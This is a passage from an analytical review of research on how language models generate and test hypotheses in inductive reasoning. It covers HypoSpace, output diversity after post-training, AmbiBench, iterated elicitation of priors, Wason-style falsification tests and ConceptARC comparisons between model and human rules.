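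Chen and colleagues tried to improve coverage by varying the temperature and by tripling the number of samples. They also tried "stratified decoding", which asks the model for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn. Their advice to change the distribution of proposals rests on this method, but it helped only four of the seven models and hurt others. The reported percentages are consistent with a list of 78 expressions, 49 simple and 29 complex, in which case a gain of 3.4 points on the complex ones amounts to one expression.

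Chen and colleagues also set the number of requests at each level of complexity based on the true distribution in the full list. A real user with an ambiguous instruction wouldn't have that list, and wouldn't need a proposer if they did. They could request equal numbers at each level, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

### Whether the missing rules matter

A proposer should favour simple rules if people mostly mean simple rules. Coverage counts all consistent hypotheses equally, but the strength of a vote depends on how much of the posterior the listed hypotheses hold. As with Ellis's coloured shapes, only the prior separates the consistent hypotheses. If each extra operator divided a rule's prior by e, as each extra word did in the word-count prior for the Number Game, the 29 complex expressions in the list of 78 would hold at most 18% of the posterior, although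 they make up 37% of the list.

For predictions in the Boolean task, the loss is smaller still. With AND, OR and NOT, three operators are enough to express 14 of the 16 possible sets of predictions. The other two, "exactly one parent has the trait" and its opposite, need four. The 0% figure is therefore less alarming than it looks. GPT-4o's 2% coverage of the complex 3D structures is more worrying, because a tall stack is a different object from a low one.

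Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary, as the "trowers" example showed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise notes that an equation may be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another.

Even if a preference for simple rules is sound, it may be a poor basis for acting on just one of them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) questions whether choosing a single hypothesis by its simplicity leads to good decisions. If a complex reading has a 5% chance of being right and ignoring it would be very harmful, it should be among the hypotheses proposed. Readings with exceptions are the obvious example, since "delete the old files except the contracts" is longer than "delete the old files".

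*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) gave models incomplete descriptions of invented worlds and asked them to propose hypotheses that explained some observations. Most of the time the models could explain all the observations, but often not with the simplest hypotheses, especially when the world was complex and called for several hypotheses. The two results are compatible, because writing a short formula is easier than finding the general principle behind a set of facts.

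### Diversity lost in training

Part of the narrowness probably comes from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three versions of this stage for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

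The "Think" version first learned to imitate reasoning written by two other models, and lost 62% of the original diversity in that step. The "Instruct" version continued from there with answers from more varied sources and regained some diversity, then lost another 23 percentage points when it trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The Think and Instruct versions ended with 38% and 34% of the original diversity. A third version skipped both steps, learned only through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and kept 93%.

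The outputs often became less varied in meaning while their wording stayed varied. In creative writing, the Think version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Such a model could produce a list of hypotheses that looks diverse but repeats one idea in different words.

Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a programming task and 83% on a test of following instructions. None of the 15 tasks asked for rules that fit a set of examples, so the connection to HypoSpace is indirect. The reasoning models covered more of the consistent rules in HypoSpace, perhaps because they made better use of their earlier answers.

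### Ways to widen the list

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the narrowing of models' answers to the people who rate answers for training. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their choices pushes the model towards typical answers. The paper proposes a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to prompt the model for several responses together with their probabilities.

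Much of the benefit of *Verbalized Sampling* may come simply from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A model that writes a list has its earlier answers in its context, as in the Zendo and HypoSpace experiments.

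Another approach separates the search for ideas from the writing of rules. *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning* (2024) has the model first list distinct concepts that might be relevant, then write a hypothesis from each. It reports that this gives more varied hypotheses without the garbled text that high temperatures produce. *GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) divides problem solving in the same way. If the model misses a concept, it can also miss every rule that depends on it. The method may also do little for HypoSpace's long Boolean expressions, because they combine the same few operators as the short ones.

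Search procedures can narrow an initially broad list of hypotheses. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* observes that evolutionary searches tend to lose diversity through selection. Its system, EvoDiverse, is designed to find a varied set of good hypotheses within a fixed testing budget. This matters for the puzzle solvers that stop at the first rule that fits every example, because they don't search for other rules that also fit.

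Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes to prompts and sampling alone can't fix the problem, and the newest work changes the training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with special tokens that each produce a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) also lets the user steer the model between kinds of answer, and reports that this preserves diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

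Outside small artificial tasks, researchers have to measure diversity without a complete list of the hypotheses that fit the examples. *GEAR* (2025) scored 50,340 hypotheses from nine models for consistency, generalizability and diversity without using reference answers, and training on those scores improved all three. A diversity score like this can show that hypotheses differ, but not how many others would also have fit. HypoSpace can count those, but the newest model it tested is GPT-5, from August 2025, and no results for later models appear to have been published.

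## Experiments that reveal the proposer's biases

An experimenter can find out which rules a model prefers even when nobody can list every rule that fits the examples. The usual method is to show the model examples that fit two rules equally well, then ask about a new case where the rules give different answers. As with "green" and "grue", the examples don't favor either rule, so the model's answer depends on its prior.

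HypoSpace revealed one bias, a preference for short rules. Other experiments measure which features of the examples a model uses, how far its prior overrides the examples, and how it tests its guesses.

### Which features a model uses

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a test of this kind called AmbiBench. Each item is a short sentence with two features, only one of which determines whether the correct label is X or Y. For example, the learner sees "The hawk is in the canyon" labeled X and "The director is in the museum" labeled Y, and must then label "The hiker is in the meadow". The answer is X if X means an outdoor location, but Y if X means an animal. Other sentences pair religious leaders with the gender of a pronoun, or proper nouns with negation.

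When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had learned from human feedback, came close. Most other models did poorly, including davinci, which had no such training. When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50% on most features. A learner with a preference can still average 50%. For example, a model that always went by location would get every item right when location was the intended feature and every item wrong when the subject was.

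In another version, the learner labelled twenty sentences and saw the correct answer after each. Every new sentence has an even chance of separating the two features, so only one run in sixteen is still ambiguous after five sentences. The best models did better than the 96 human participants, but all the models and participants fell well short of an ideal learner, which makes no mistakes once the examples have ruled out one of the features. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the models' performance superhuman, because people may tire or lose concentration over twenty sentences.

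After fine-tuning on 272 ambiguous examples built around four of the features, davinci caught up with text-davinci-002 on the other two. The same amount of training on unambiguous examples made no difference. Before fine-tuning, davinci could probably detect the features but had not learned to work out which one mattered.

The models often couldn't name the feature they were using. After the twenty examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models what the withheld category was. The models had labelled the sentences well, but they struggled to name any category except religious leaders and proper nouns, which they sometimes got right. The test was small, with ten or twenty answers per feature, but it suggests that the features a model uses to label cases may differ from the ones it would write down as a proposer.

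Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used more natural text in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one task, every review labeled 1 was a positive film review and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. After 16 examples, the model had to label reviews on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. They measured the share of answers that matched each feature. The two shares add up to 100%, so 50% for each means no preference.

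Both davinci and text-davinci-002 were strongly biased towards sentiment over topic, length, final punctuation and the presence of words such as "food". On tasks with pairs of texts, davinci tended to use shallow cues, such as whether the same words appeared in both texts, while text-davinci-002 tended to use the feature the dataset's designers intended, such as whether one sentence follows from the other. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's training on instructions may have included similar tasks. Neither model showed a clear bias when the alternatives were whether an online comment was toxic and, for instance, which religion it mentioned.

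They then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models used that feature, averaged over several tasks. The "usual" feature is the one the dataset was designed around. Its columns leave out the sentiment tasks, where the models needed no steering.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, usual feature | text-davinci-002, usual feature | davinci, other feature | text-davinci-002, other feature |
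|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Labels with a meaning, such as "short" and "long" | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| An instruction that names the feature | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| An explanation after each example | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Some examples that fit only the chosen feature | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

The last row is the most relevant to proposing and filtering. Even when some examples contradicted the usual feature, text-davinci-002 used the other one only 51.6% of the time. A strict filter would have rejected the usual feature after one such example. Writing down hypotheses and checking them can therefore correct a bias that persists when a model answers directly, as long as the proposer includes the less favoured hypothesis.

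These results are now history. They describe models from 2022 and earlier, and the percentages are no guide to current ones.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

A choice between two features reveals only which one a model prefers. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover a model's whole prior over a quantity. In-context learning means learning from material in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In the iterated version, each answer supplies the data for the next prompt. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they repeated three steps:

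1. They told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked it to predict his lifespan.
2. A program drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. The new age went into the next prompt.

They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each. Psychologists had already used the procedure with people.

A short calculation shows why the chain should settle on the prior. Suppose that in some round the answers h already follow the prior p(h). The program draws data d from p(d | h), so the data follow

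Σ p(h) p(d | h) = p(d), summing over h.

The model then answers with a random draw h′ from its posterior p(h′ | d), so the new answers follow

Σ p(d) p(h′ | d) = p(h′), summing over d.

That is the prior again, so a chain that reaches the prior stays there. If every answer can eventually lead to every other, the chain will reach the prior from any ordinary starting point.

The calculation assumes that the model samples hypotheses from its posterior. If the model gives its most probable hypothesis instead, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and each produces its own typical data 80% of the time and the other's 20% of the time. If A has a prior of 0.7, a model that samples will produce a chain that spends 70% of its time on A. A model that always picks the more probable hypothesis will follow the latest data, so its chain will spend half its time on each.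 If A's prior is 0.9, that model will pick A whatever the data, and the prior estimated from the chain will be 1.

Zhu and Griffiths set the temperature to 1, so GPT-4 sampled its answers. But these are samples from the posterior only if GPT-4's output probabilities behave like posterior probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths call this the method's key assumption and cite some theoretical and experimental support for it.

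The way the program draws the data must also match the model's assumptions. A random age between 1 and the man's lifespan is a fairly natural choice for a man met by chance. A random draw is much less natural in a later chain about the arrival of superhuman AI, where the prompt gave a year for human-level AI that the program had drawn uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's last prediction for superhuman AI. The median prediction was 2042. However, a model that simply added nine years to each year it was given would also produce a chain that averages 2042, even without a separate estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive. The figure may therefore reflect the gap GPT-4 predicts between the two events.

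A coin task has a similar problem. A program gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, GPT-4 estimated how many of another hundred would be heads, and the program used that estimate as the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Over repeated rounds, the estimates moved toward 0% and 100%, as they had in experiments with people. But a learner that just repeated the proportion it saw would drift to the same extremes, because after ten heads or ten tails its estimate would never change again. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 would predict most coins to be heavily biased, even though this learner can be described mathematically as having a prior concentrated at the extremes.

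The best test of a recovered prior is whether it predicts new answers. Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's recovered prior with a uniform prior, which treats all strengths of cause as equally plausible, in a task about proteins that switch genes on or off. For proteins that switch genes on, the recovered prior's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's new judgments, against 0.85 for the uniform prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlation was 0.79 against 0.72, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger (0.27 against 0.26). The recovered prior seems to reflect something real about GPT-4, but not much more than the uniform prior already captured.

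This result is also historical, and it concerns quantities rather than written rules. The same chain could use rules if a program drew each new set of examples from the last rule the model wrote. That would also reduce the doubt about the likelihood, because the prompt could state exactly how the program chose the examples.

### When the prior overrides the examples

In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked GPT-4o to write hypotheses for five tasks, including telling truthful hotel reviews from invented ones, recognising unhealthy comments in online conversations, and finding pneumonia in chest X-rays. It wrote five hypotheses for each task, either from a task description and 30 labelled examples or from the description alone. A model then used each hypothesis to classify new cases.

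Removing the examples made almost no difference. The average hypothesis classified 62.7% of cases correctly with examples and 62.1% without. Guessing would give 50%. The best of the five hypotheses reached 68.6% either way. Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open model, Qwen2-VL, gave similar results. Nine people compared pairs of hypotheses on three of the tasks and slightly preferred the ones GPT-4o had written without examples.

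Changing the examples also had little effect. Liu and colleagues swapped the labels of the two classes, assigned labels at random, or showed examples of only one class, and accuracy mostly changed by less than three percentage points. The exception was hotel reviews, where swapping the labels lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points and changed nearly half of the predictions, so the examples clearly affected the rules for that task.

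In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern of positive sentiment from six examples and list the ones that supported its description. They replaced up to five of the six with negative texts. Even with five replaced, GPT-4o avoided citing the negative texts and listed about one example on average, the remaining positive one.

The task description is evidence too, so GPT-4o isn't necessarily ignoring evidence when it resists the swapped labels. A person asked to describe positive reviews and given five negative ones would probably suspect a mistake in the labels. This resistance is useful if the labels are wrong, but harmful if the user means something unusual by "positive". Because every prompt contained a description, the experiment can't separate the model's prior from its reliance on the description. The scoring also used the correct labels, so a proposer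 that followed the swapped ones would have scored worse.

Examples matter much more when the task is unfamiliar. In Qiu and colleagues' list functions, which came without a description of the rule, a few wrong outputs in the examples sharply reduced GPT-4's success. GPT-4o's training data contains a lot about what makes a review sound fake, but the model can infer which numbers a particular list function deletes only from the examples.

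Labelled data still helped Liu and colleagues at the filtering stage. They ranked hypotheses by their accuracy on a separate set of labelled cases, gave GPT-4o the best ones with their scores, and asked it for better ones. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.8%, even though GPT-4o never saw a labelled example. This supports using the model to propose hypotheses and labelled data to filter them. However, the temperature was almost zero, so the study shows the hypotheses GPT-4o was most likely to write, not the wider range it might have written in a hundred varied samples.

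### How a model tests its own guess

Whether a learner discovers that its favourite hypothesis is wrong can depend on the questions it asks. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. People tended to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and to try triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Six people got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 got there eventually. The six had tried 1.79 triples that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

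Psychologists call this tendency confirmation bias. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that a test that fits the guess can still refute it, depending on how the guess relates to the hidden rule.

| The guess is … | Guess | Hidden rule | Test that fits the guess | Test that doesn't fit the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | even numbers that go up by two | increasing numbers | always gets "yes", so it can't refute the guess | 1, 2, 3 gets "yes" and refutes it |
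| too broad | at least one prime | all primes | 4, 7, 9 gets "no" and refutes it | always gets "no", so it can't refute the guess |
| partly right | all even | increasing numbers | 6, 4, 2 gets "no" and refutes it | 1, 2, 3 gets "yes" and refutes it |

A test meant to disprove a guess can also fail to separate it from other hypotheses. The triple 9, 5, 1 breaks both "even numbers that go up by two" and "increasing numbers", so the answer "no" can't separate them. A learner considering both hypotheses can separate them with a triple that fits only one, such as 1, 2, 3. Choosing tests by expected information gain favors such triples, and the learner doesn't have to decide whether a test counts as confirming or disconfirming.

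In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven model set-ups on a version of Wason's task. Three sizes of the open model Qwen3 each counted as two set-ups, one with extended reasoning and one without. Each starting triple fitted four rules, and each rule served in turn as the hidden one. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each game, the model alternated between guessing the rule and testing a triple for 45 rounds. Each set-up played 80 games.

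With the basic instructions, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every set-up mostly chose triples that fitted its own guess. For every 100 that fitted, the set-ups tried between 14 and 72 that didn't. Those that tried a larger share of triples that didn't fit tended to succeed more often.

The team then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. For "think in opposites", they told the model to pick a feature of the last triple and try a triple with the opposite feature. For "dual goal", they told it to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED, where MED covers everything that isn't DAX. For the six set-ups with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the opposites prompt and 57% with the dual goal. The paper's headline figure, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the results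 for these six set-ups, not for all eleven. Without reasoning, the opposites prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the dual goal lowered it to 13%.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models to imitate the tests that the models had proposed under the opposites prompt. After this training, the models did better than before when they weren't given the prompt, and some of the improvement carried over to a game of working out which objects set off a machine. The smallest model also became better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before the training. A larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to rule out chance.

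The ratio is an imperfect measure of bias because some of the hidden rules were narrow, such as "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers". If the rule is "all primes" and the model guesses "at least one prime", testing 4, 7, 9 would show that the guess is wrong, yet the test counts as confirmatory because it fits the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's argument but keep Wason's measure because they say their rules are generally broad. A game also counts as a success if any guess is right, so a model can do well by making many different guesses as well as by testing carefully.

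*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) addresses the problem of narrow rules through the design of its games. It replaces numbers with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting items come from a narrower category inside it. A player given a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis may well guess "vertebrates". Any other vertebrate it tries will get a "yes", so it has to try something like an insect to learn that the rule is broader. Twelve models played 100 games of up to 20 turns each.

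Models that reason at length before answering usually did better than those trained only to follow instructions. GPT-5.2-Chat identified 75% of the rules, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B identified 68%. The best instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3.1, identified 41%, and the other instruction-tuned models 33% to 35%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, with GPT-5-Nano identifying only 12%. The instruction-tuned models chose items that fitted their guess in 66% to 82% of tests, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Across the twelve models, those that ran such confirmatory tests more often tended to identify fewer rules (a rank correlation of −0.78).

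Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini classify how each guess related to the hidden rule. For nearly all the models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, as the design intended. The share of tests that refuted a wrong guess ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. One weakness is that GPT-5-Mini was also one of the players. Each model also judged its own games, but the judges' mistakes had no clear effect on whether the player won.

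The two studies differ on how reasoning helps. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that most reasoning models test their guesses more critically. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on in the largest Qwen3, success rose from 33% to 41%, but the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The smaller versions showed the same pattern. This comparison is cleaner because it keeps the underlying model the same, whereas the twelve players differ in size, maker and training. Reasoning may help partly by improving the guesses. The remedies are better evidence that testing matters than the correlations are, because changing the instructions changed the results. But a prompt about opposites could suggest new hypotheses as well as new tests.

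The category game also doesn't show that strong models can identify when to seek disconfirmation. Tests outside the current guess are nearly always useful in this game, so a model that made them by default would do just as well. Using hidden rules narrower than the obvious guess would show whether a model can switch strategy.

Some failures began with the hypotheses. In lost games, players more often made guesses that only partly overlapped with the rule, and some guessed spelling patterns, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one spelling guess in 92% of its lost games. It may have turned to spelling only after running out of better ideas, so these guesses could be a result of failure as much as a cause.

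### When people share the bias

People who show a system a bat, a skimmer and a dormouse rarely have spelling in mind, so a strong prior against spelling rules would save time. The preference for sentiment is probably useful in the same way. Suppose nine out of ten people who label film and restaurant reviews as in Si and colleagues' example mean sentiment, and one means topic. A model that always assumes sentiment will be right for nine of them from the start, while a model that picks at random will be right for about five. But the tenth person will get a wrong answer on every review where the two features disagree. A proposer can avoid these errors and keep most of the benefit if it writes down both hypotheses, gives sentiment more weight, and asks the user when the difference matters.

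A model can also lack a bias that people have. In AmbiBench's two-example version, people were right every time when the hidden feature was negation, even though the prompt gave no hint of it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable and that the models didn't. Only eight or nine people were tested per feature, but that many correct guesses would be unlikely by chance. If someone's examples differ by the word "not", a proposer meant to match human expectations should probably rank negation near the top of its list.

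A model's prior can be more accurate than people's and therefore less like theirs. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's prior for the length of a pharaoh's reign was more realistic than people's, because people tend to apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt and guess too high. GPT-4's prior is better for answering questions about history. But someone who asks for a list of pharaohs with unusually short reigns may be judging "short" against a mistaken idea of a normal reign, and a model with the more accurate prior could misunderstand them.

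Biases are most worrying when the user neither shares nor notices them. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create online storage for a company's employees. Both employees had Japanese names, and both commands put the storage in a Japanese data centre. The model then had to write a command for someone with a different kind of name. The examples fit both "always use this data centre" and "choose a data centre that matches the person's name". The model switched to another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One more example with a name of the same origin nearly always corrected this, but a user may never notice the changed region in a long command with many settings.

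## Comparisons between models' hypotheses and people's

If a model guesses rules the way people do, it is more likely to guess what a particular person means. To test for this resemblance, some researchers use a model's weighted hypotheses to predict how people will respond to a set of examples. Others ask models and people to write down a rule, then judge whether it is the one the task's designer intended. Models have predicted people's answers fairly well, but have done noticeably less well at stating the intended rule.

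### Ratings in the Number Game

Tenenbaum's eight players rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely each number was to belong with the examples. Ellis tried to predict their average rating for every test number using 50 to 100 English hypotheses. The fit was decent with an off-the-shelf language model's scores as the prior, and very close after he tuned the prior on human ratings. To tune it, he converted each hypothesis into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning and learned how much each of them should raise or lower the hypothesis's prior.

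Ellis also changed parts of the method to see which mattered. Python hypotheses fitted the ratings much worse than English ones, even with a tuned prior. The fit was also poor when the model generated hypotheses without being given the examples, because there are too many possible number concepts to guess the right ones by chance. GPT-4's direct yes-or-no answers were very different from the players' ratings, though that doesn't make them wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60.

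Codex, the proposer, exposed its probabilities, so Ellis could compare dividing by them with the shortcut of removing duplicates. The shortcut fitted people slightly better. When he replaced Codex with Llama 2, an open and presumably weaker model, the fit was worse with few samples but nearly as good with more.

The data come from only eight players and eight sets of examples. When tuning the prior, Ellis left out the rating he was about to predict, but ratings of other numbers after the same examples seem to have stayed in the tuning data. This makes the decent fit of the untuned prior valuable evidence, since that version had only a handful of fitted settings.

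Tenenbaum's model used more than 5,000 hypotheses for this game. Ellis reasons that if 50 to 100 hypotheses are enough to match the average responses of eight people, each person might need to consider only a couple of dozen. That number is psychologically plausible, but he inferred it from the averages and didn't test it on individual players.

### Learning an alien word

Ellis's second test used a much larger dataset that other researchers had collected from 1,596 people. Each participant tried to learn the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw a batch of one to five shapes, which varied in size, colour and form, and marked the ones they thought were wudsy. They then saw the correct answers and moved on to a new batch. The word stood for one of 112 logical concepts, and about 20 people worked through each sequence of examples.

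Ellis modelled the first 15 batches, where most of the learning happened. GPT-4 proposed 100 new hypotheses for each batch, and the model gradually gave earlier examples less weight, as human memory might. With a tuned prior, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses, far more than GPT-4 did by answering directly. Its accuracy was within three percentage points of people's.

The program-induction system with 28 hand-picked primitives fitted people's responses somewhat less well, despite having large advantages. It made about a billion proposals, which amounted to 45,000 distinct concepts, and its search also used batches that participants hadn't yet seen when they answered.

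Ellis tuned the prior on responses from one group of people per concept. The 81% figure comes from testing it on a second group per concept, who had seen different examples of the same 112 concepts. The result therefore shows that the prior generalizes to new people and new examples, but doesn't show whether it generalizes to new concepts.

The two concepts Ellis invented, "majority colour" and "least common colour", are a better test of that. Using the prior it already had, Ellis's model correctly predicted that people would learn the majority-colour rule after two batches. It predicted four batches for the least common colour, and people took three. These results are encouraging, but only 16 people took part, split between the two concepts and recruited mainly through a message to Ellis's department.

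### Lists, distractions and Zendo

Piriyakulkij and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to sequences of examples. Their largest dataset covered 250 list functions, which people had tried to learn from ten examples shown one at a time. Earlier researchers had modelled the same data with a specially designed programming language, searching up to 500,000 programs for each new example. The new model used five proposals but was much better at predicting which functions people found easy or hard.

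The team also compared learning curves, which show how accuracy changes from one example to the next. On 70 of 100 functions, their model was closer to people's curves than either the older system or a version of their model that processed all the examples together. It didn't capture every detail of the curves, and being the closest of three models doesn't guarantee a good fit. But the result suggests that the order in which people see the examples affects what they learn.

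The anchoring experiments support this too. When 31 comes late in a run of multiples of three, people tend to stick with "multiples of three", and they do so more firmly if they have to memorise three unrelated numbers while they play. The extra task makes almost no difference when 30, 31 and 33 come first. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the stronger anchoring by cutting the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20. A smaller pool is a natural way to represent divided attention, but the model does not predict how much a distraction should shrink it.

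In Zendo, people built seven arrangements before judging eight new ones. They were better at recognising arrangements that broke the rule than ones that followed it. The model reproduced this difference, while a language model answering directly did not. Some of the match may come from the team's choice of likelihood. Before any data come in, their formula gives an arrangement that follows the rule about a 70% chance of a "yes", and one that breaks it about a 90% chance of a "no".

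Giving the Zendo model more computation eventually made it fit people less well, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues take as a sign that people consider only a few hypotheses. Similarly, Ellis could tune the prior to make the model slightly more accurate than people on the alien words, but it then predicted their responses less well. A designer therefore has to choose whether the system should find the hidden rule or make the same guesses as a typical human learner, including the wrong ones.

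### Right answers from unintended rules

None of these comparisons required people to state a rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined stated rules using ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids, which gives 480 tasks.

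The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received each grid as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to return a rule in words and an output grid. In the main comparison they could also write and run Python code. The human data came from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers and described their rules.

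The team sorted the rules into three groups: correct-intended rules capture the designers' concept, correct-unintended rules fit the demonstrations some other way, and incorrect rules don't fit them. The first column of figures in the table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct output grid. The other columns divide up the rules that came with those correct grids, also in percent.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
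|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, without Python | 77.1 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| o3, with Python | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Python | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Python | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3's grids were correct 77.1% of the time, and people's 73.0%. But 32% of those correct grids from o3 came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Grid accuracy therefore considerably overstates how often o3 found the concept behind the puzzle.

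The size of the gap is uncertain, because nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, people's share of unintended or incorrect rules would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as o3's share with Python. That assumption is extreme, since 91% of the human rules that the team could classify captured the intended concept.

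People's rules were also recorded only for tasks they had solved. When o3 without Python got a grid wrong, 48% of its rules were correct-unintended, and some of the people who drew wrong grids may have had such rules in mind too. Over all attempts, o3 produced a correct grid with an intended rule 53% of the time. People did so at least 54% of the time, or about 67% if the unclassified rules were like the classified ones.

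Other evidence suggests that people can arrive at the same wrong rule. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who could make up to three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group of 40 and 80% in an online group of 220. People who answered incorrectly often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the examples led them to the same misreading.

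### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each demonstration shows several coloured objects, and the output leaves out the highest and the lowest. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was essentially the same, but o3's was to remove all the smallest objects, which didn't fit every demonstration.

Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations without mentioning top or bottom. It sorted the objects by size, broke ties using the number for each colour, and removed the first two objects on the list. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a person looking at the picture couldn't see this pattern.

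In a made-up example, the two rules give the same answer for one grid and different answers for another. The first grid has three objects of equal size, which from top to bottom are blue (1), yellow (4) and red (2). The intended rule removes the top and bottom objects, and Gemini's removes the two with the lowest numbers, so both leave yellow. If the order is instead yellow, blue, red, the intended rule leaves blue, but Gemini's still leaves yellow. On the real test grid, Gemini's answer was wrong.

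In another puzzle, the task was to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude proposed a similar rule, which was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them and choose the second smallest. The rule fitted the demonstrations and happened to pick the correct colour for the test row, so it counts as a success when scoring is based on correct grids.

Because the colour numbers are arbitrary, renumbering the colours throughout a puzzle could expose such rules. A rule that removes the top and bottom objects would still work, but one that sorts by colour number would usually fail. Beger and colleagues ran a related check on GPT-5.2, a newer model, by replacing the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". On the original ARC puzzles, accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from 23% to 17% and from 23% to 13%. The model evidently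 relies on the familiar format, but the test can't show how often it uses numerical shortcuts, because unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for it to read.

### How much depends on the judges

Sorting rules into intended and unintended ones takes judgment. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average. That is enough agreement to support a claim of a large difference between people and models, but not a small one.

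Some unintended rules may just express the intended concept in a programmer's terms. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed a rule based on cells next to an empty area that connects to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this as a substitute for containment, though it is close to how a programmer would define "outside". If the two versions always give the same answer, the difference doesn't matter to a user who only cares about the result.

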